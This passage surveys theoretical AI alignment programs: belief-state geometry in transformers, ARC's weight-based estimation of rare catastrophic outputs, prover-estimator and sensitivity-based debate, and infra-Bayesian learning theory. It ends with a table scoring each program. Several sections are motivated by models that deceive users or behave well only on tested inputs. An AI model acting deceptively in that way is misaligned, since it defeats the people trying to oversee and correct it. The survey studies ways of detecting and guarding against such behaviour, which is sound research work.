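Computational mechanics is an older theory of how much an observer must remember about a process to predict it as well as possible. Suppose a machine is in state A or state B, but an observer can see only the symbols it prints. It prints a 1 with probability 0.8 in state A and 0.2 in state B, and after each symbol it switches state with probability 0.1. An observer who starts at 50–50 and sees a 1 should put the chance that the machine was in state A at 80 percent, and the chance that it is in A after a possible switch at 74 percent. A second 1 would raise that 74 percent to about 84 percent after the next possible switch, while a 0 would lower it to about 43 percent.

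The observer's belief is a point on a line when there are two hidden states, and a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty when there are three. Each new symbol moves the point. For some processes, plotting the beliefs after every possible sequence of symbols produces a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) explains how this relates to AI. The best possible predictor has to keep track of these beliefs, so a network trained only to predict the next symbol may learn to represent them.

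Adam Shai and colleagues tested this in 2024 on a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. According to *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), they found a linear image of the predicted pattern, including its fractal structure, in the network's internal activity. A linear map can stretch, rotate or flatten a cloud of points but can't bend it, so the researchers could not have created the fractal just by choosing a convenient way to read the activity.

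Later experiments found that transformers don't update their beliefs exactly as an ideal observer would. *Constrained belief updates* explains some of the differences through the workings of attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions. Other recent work looks for "factored" representations, in which a network tracks separate parts of a process separately. This can save a lot of space. For example, ten independent machines with three states each have 59,049 joint states, but tracking each machine separately takes only 20 numbers.

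In all these tests the experimenters know the hidden states because they invented the process. Nobody has a list of the hidden states behind English, so researchers can't yet use the theory to work out what pattern to look for in a commercial chatbot. A network may also contain information that it never uses. Ji and colleagues cite such a finding for networks trained on brackets, so they relied on removing components as well as reading them.

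The best reply is that using invented processes makes the test strict. *Beliefs in feedback* points out that the space of beliefs, its dimension and the rule for updating them all have exact formulas. The prediction is fixed before anyone looks inside the network, so it can fail. The 2024 result is therefore a good exemplar, much as the mercury experiment was for chaos theory, but it doesn't establish that reading a network's beliefs would expose a system that was deceiving its users.

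### Estimating behaviour from weights

Developers usually find out how a model behaves by running it on many inputs, which is a poor way to learn about very rare failures. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, hopes to estimate the probability of such failures from the model's weights instead. In an example from ARC's *Competing with sampling*, an output is catastrophic only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Estimating the probability of a catastrophic output by sampling would take around 10¹⁸ inputs. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate the probability of each separately, with about three million inputs in all, and multiply the results.

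ARC conjectures that something similar is possible for every kind of network. Its "matching sampling principle" requires an estimator that receives the weights and an explanation of their structure at most about as long as the list of weights. In the time it takes to run the network on a given number of random inputs, the estimator must be at least as accurate, on average over a range of questions, as sampling those inputs.

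The estimator must also be "mechanistic", which roughly means that its estimates never rely on the assumption that untested inputs give similar outputs to tested ones. Suppose a network takes 30 binary digits as input and outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested. Estimating by sampling would put the average output at 1. A mechanistic estimator whose estimate was otherwise zero would raise it only to about one in ten million, because only 100 of the billion or so possible inputs have been tested. ARC wants this caution because a deceptive model might behave well on every input its developers try. It admits that it has no formal definition of "mechanistic".

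The average output of a single artificial neuron can be estimated without samples. One common kind of neuron leaves positive inputs unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. If its input follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, its average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An estimate from 100 random samples would typically be off by about 0.06. In a wide network with random weights, the inputs to the next layer also approximately follow a bell curve, so the calculation can continue layer by layer, with corrections for deviations from that curve.

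Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, worked out those corrections for networks with random weights and a fixed number of layers. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a simple network in which every neuron feeds into every neuron of the next layer. With *n* neurons in each layer, sampling reaches a typical error of ε in time proportional to *n*²/ε². They proved that their best method takes time proportional to only *n*/ε² if ε is small enough and the neurons follow polynomial formulas. In tests on networks with four hidden layers of 256 ordinary neurons, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic.

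The method did even better on rare events. According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, it sometimes estimated a probability to within 30 percent when the event was 100 times too rare for sampling to detect with the same computation. It often took longer to run than sampling, because nobody had optimized it for real hardware.

ARC also announced a public contest to improve these methods, with at least $100,000 in prizes, and wrote that its own methods "break down as the depth grows". The second phase, which closed in October 2026, used networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. Because the contest has an exact score, outsiders can work on the problem without sharing ARC's views about AI.

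All these networks have random weights, so they do nothing useful and raise no safety concerns. An earlier ARC paper, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), compared ways of estimating the probability of rare outputs from small trained language models. The most accurate methods searched for inputs likely to produce the rare output, so they still depended on running the model.

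David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from 2023 to 2025, left very sceptical of its plan. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* he argues that some of a model's behaviour has no deeper explanation. For example, a language model puts "Obama" after "Barack" because people do. If ARC's method accepts that as a brute fact, it might also accept "this model behaves well whenever we test it" as one, and so could miss deception. Matolcsi also doubted that anyone could get a search for explanations to focus its limited capacity on deception and ignore the many details that don't matter.

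ARC said in a 2026 reply that its plan had changed, and that it now accepts brute facts only about the data a model learns from and wants to explain everything the network computes from them. For example, it should be possible to calculate from the weights how much less often a chess program wins after losing its queen. A simple fact about which words follow others can be accepted without explanation, but "this model always behaves well" can't, because it is about as complicated as the model. ARC acknowledges that this makes the agenda look much more ambitious.

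The new plan answers Matolcsi's objection in principle, but ARC has yet to carry it out. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher writes that the group doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial case of finding structure in weights and using it to improve an estimate. He adds that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who returned as ARC's director in 2026, gives its most ambitious goals about a 10 percent chance. He also thinks that if the plan is going to fail, there is a significant probability that ARC will know within 6 to 12 months, which is a shorter deadline than most theorists offer funders.

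### Debate

AI companies train language models partly on people's judgments of their answers. This stops working when people can't tell whether an answer is right. In debate, one AI system defends an answer, another attacks it, and a person judges. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a long piece of code. The attacking system disputes one function, then one step within it, and finally which version of a software library is in use. The judge can check that last point without understanding the rest.

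A dishonest debater can defeat the simplest version of debate. Suppose Alice claims that a huge number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Bob can run a quick test that shows the number has factors, but not what they are. Alice divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains one. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but he can't say which without factoring the number, which would take far too long. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument, and such arguments also arose in experiments without anyone planning them.

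Brown-Cohen and colleagues responded by having Bob give the probability that each of Alice's smaller claims is true, instead of having him find the flaw. Alice then has to pick a probability that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. If she doesn't know where the flaw is either, she can gain very little.

Their theorem makes these assumptions:

- The question has a yes-or-no answer, and whichever answer is right has a proof that someone could check in a reasonable number of steps by consulting human judgment.
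- The proof splits into a few smaller claims, each of which splits again, down to *d* levels.
- Alice has a strategy that answers every one of these claims correctly.
- The argument is "stable": if each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, for some fixed number ρ (rho).

The third and fourth assumptions may fail on at most a fraction ε/ρ^(*d*+1) of questions. Training must also bring both debaters close to an equilibrium in which Alice does as well as she can, given that Bob will respond optimally to whatever she does. The theorem then guarantees that Alice answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly.

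With ε at 1 percent, Alice is right more than 95 percent of the time. But if ρ is 4 and there are three levels, each of those two assumptions may fail on at most one question in 25,600. The computation Bob needs also grows exponentially with the number of smaller claims at each step. For ten claims, one factor in the bound is about a billion.

An argument that most published studies support a drug gives a typical value of ρ. If Alice says that two-thirds of the studies support it when most are actually against it, she must have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the studies. These make up at least a quarter of the studies she counts as favourable, so if Bob checks one of the studies she counts as favourable at random, he has at least a one-in-four chance of catching her, and ρ is 4. If she claims only 50 supporting studies out of 99, a single error could reverse the result, and Bob would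 have to check all 50.

In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) built a simpler procedure on this idea. Bob can win by showing that Alice's argument depends too delicately on its parts. Otherwise he picks one part at random, weighted by how much it matters, and the debate continues there. With ρ at 4 and three levels, he has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false claim. Repeating the debate 300 times would leave less than a 1 percent chance of missing it. By comparison, 99 claims at each step would produce about 970,000 claims at the bottom level.

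The new procedure also gives a stronger guarantee, that honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, for every individual question instead of on average. Li and colleagues also proved that no procedure needs substantially fewer human judgments if it treats the judge as a black box, asking for answers without using any knowledge of how people reach them. Theorists will therefore have to model human judgment to reduce the number much further.

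The theorems depend on the assumptions that human judgments are correct and that training finds the equilibrium. AISI includes the second assumption in its list of open questions, and adds that even a small error rate could be disastrous where one mistake can do large-scale harm. Li and colleagues partly address the training problem by arguing that training can reach their kind of equilibrium more easily, but they don't have a comparable answer for judges who make systematic mistakes.

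Debate theorists have also had to correct their own work. Brown-Cohen and colleagues disclose that an earlier version of their main theorem was wrong because of how they had defined stability. Three of the paper's authors found and fixed the error, and later wrote the 2026 paper with Brown-Cohen. Rogaway had the same experience with definitions in cryptography. The correction is also a sign that people are reading the proofs closely enough to build on them.

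Engineers have begun to use related methods. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which debate helped weaker language models judge other models' answers. They also cite a large training run for mathematical reasoning in which one model criticised a proof and another criticised that criticism.

### The learning-theoretic agenda

Most theorems about learning assume that the truth is among the possibilities the learner considers. An AI system in the real world can't meet this condition, because the world contains people and other machines, some of which may be predicting what the system will do. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Vanessa Kosoy described infra-Bayesianism, the best-known part of her agenda, as a mathematical framework for handling this problem.

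An infra-Bayesian hypothesis, unlike an ordinary Bayesian one, doesn't have to assign a probability to everything the learner might see. Suppose a machine prints a stream of 0s and 1s in which every second digit is 0, and something far too complicated to model produces the rest. A learner can adopt the hypothesis "every second digit is 0" without guessing about the others. The learner chooses whatever does best in the worst case its hypothesis allows. If it can pay 50 cents before each digit for a ticket worth $1 if that digit is 0, it buys on every second turn and makes a certain profit of 50 cents each time. On the other turns it could lose its money, so it doesn't buy.

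In this example, the agent prepares for the worst only about the digits its hypothesis leaves open, and it acts confidently on the rest. It can therefore still act, though someone might expect an agent that always prepares for the worst to do nothing.

Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* gives the exact definitions. The most important is regret, the gap between how well an agent did and how well it could have done if it had known its environment from the start. Another is a trap, a mistake the agent can never undo. Suppose one of two levers pays a dollar a day and the other ends the game for good, with nothing to show which is which. No agent can guarantee low regret here, because it can only find out by pulling a lever, and that might end the game. A theorem about learning therefore has to exclude traps or use a weaker standard of success. These definitions are more precise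 than most discussions of what it would mean for an AI system to learn safely.

The connection to actual systems is much less developed. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Diffractor and Vanessa described the theory's uses for groups of agents and for embedded agency as more speculative. Critics can also say that the theorems concern idealised learners that nobody could run. AISI wants guarantees for agents that would work on today's largest computers, and lists this among the questions on which it knows of no earlier work.

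Kosoy has at least proposed where to look. In the same list, she names two of her mathematical languages for writing down hypotheses and asks whether an agent could use one of them to plan and to calculate its expected regret in a reasonable amount of time. A proof that it could would answer part of the objection, but it wouldn't show that a language model trained by gradient descent behaves like such an agent.

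### Who pays

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, runs the Alignment Project, which funds outside researchers. The project's agenda includes a call for work on the local learning coefficient, debate and Kosoy's hypothesis languages, so one public funder is interested in three of these five programs. This is only weak evidence of patronage, because inviting work doesn't mean funding it.

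Debate has the most varied support. Its recent theorists work at Google DeepMind and at American universities. Geoffrey Irving did his part of the 2025 paper at the UK institute before moving to Resolution, which Coefficient Giving funds. ARC has employed theorists since at least 2022 and now offers its own prizes. Kosoy leads research at two small organisations, CORAL and ALTER, while studying for a doctorate at the Technion in Israel. She was already working full-time on alignment in 2021, when she was a research associate at MIRI. The Pythia experiment came from the University of California, Los Angeles's computer science department, so it counts as work done from an ordinary university post.

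### Scores on the five features

The table uses the same rules as the one for the twelve past programs. Debate is the only one of the five programs with a clear yes for engineering practice, the feature with the highest likelihood ratio among those twelve. It gets a yes because developers already depend on human judgments, and at least one team has trained a model in a way similar to debate. ARC's entry is disputed because most of the evidence that developers want its estimates comes from ARC itself. All five programs have at least some problems that are stated more exactly than corrigibility is in agent foundations.

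| Program | Central quantity | Exemplars | Practice | Exact problems | Patronage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular learning theory | Disputed: λ has a definition, but estimates for large networks depend on the method; link to safety unproved | Yes: exact values for simple networks | Disputed: developers want warning of sudden changes, but simpler measures may do | Yes: find λ for a given network | Disputed: mostly ordinary posts |
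| Computational mechanics | Disputed: anyone can calculate beliefs for an invented process, but nobody can for English; link to safety unproved | Yes: the 2024 test, which others have extended | Disputed: developers want to know what networks represent, but not yet in these terms | Yes: predict the pattern for a given process | Disputed: recent, with little sign of long commitments |
| ARC | Yes: error for a given amount of computation, though only in random networks; link to safety unproved | Yes: a published algorithm that contestants can improve | Disputed: sampling misses rare failures, but the demand comes mainly from ARC | Disputed: exact for the contest, but "mechanistic" has no definition | Yes: paid theorists for several years |
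| Debate | Disputed: ρ is exact for a fully specified argument, but few real arguments are; the link to correct answers depends on the theorem's assumptions | Yes: each procedure improves on an earlier one | Yes: developers need to judge answers they can't check | Yes: how many human judgments are enough? | Yes: company, government and university posts |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | Disputed: regret has a definition, but nobody can calculate it for a deployed AI system; link to safety unproved | Disputed: others can rework the theorems, but few outsiders use them | Disputed: real systems meet situations their designers left out, but engineers don't use this theory | Yes: prove a limit on regret for a given class of environments | Yes: dedicated posts since at least 2021 |
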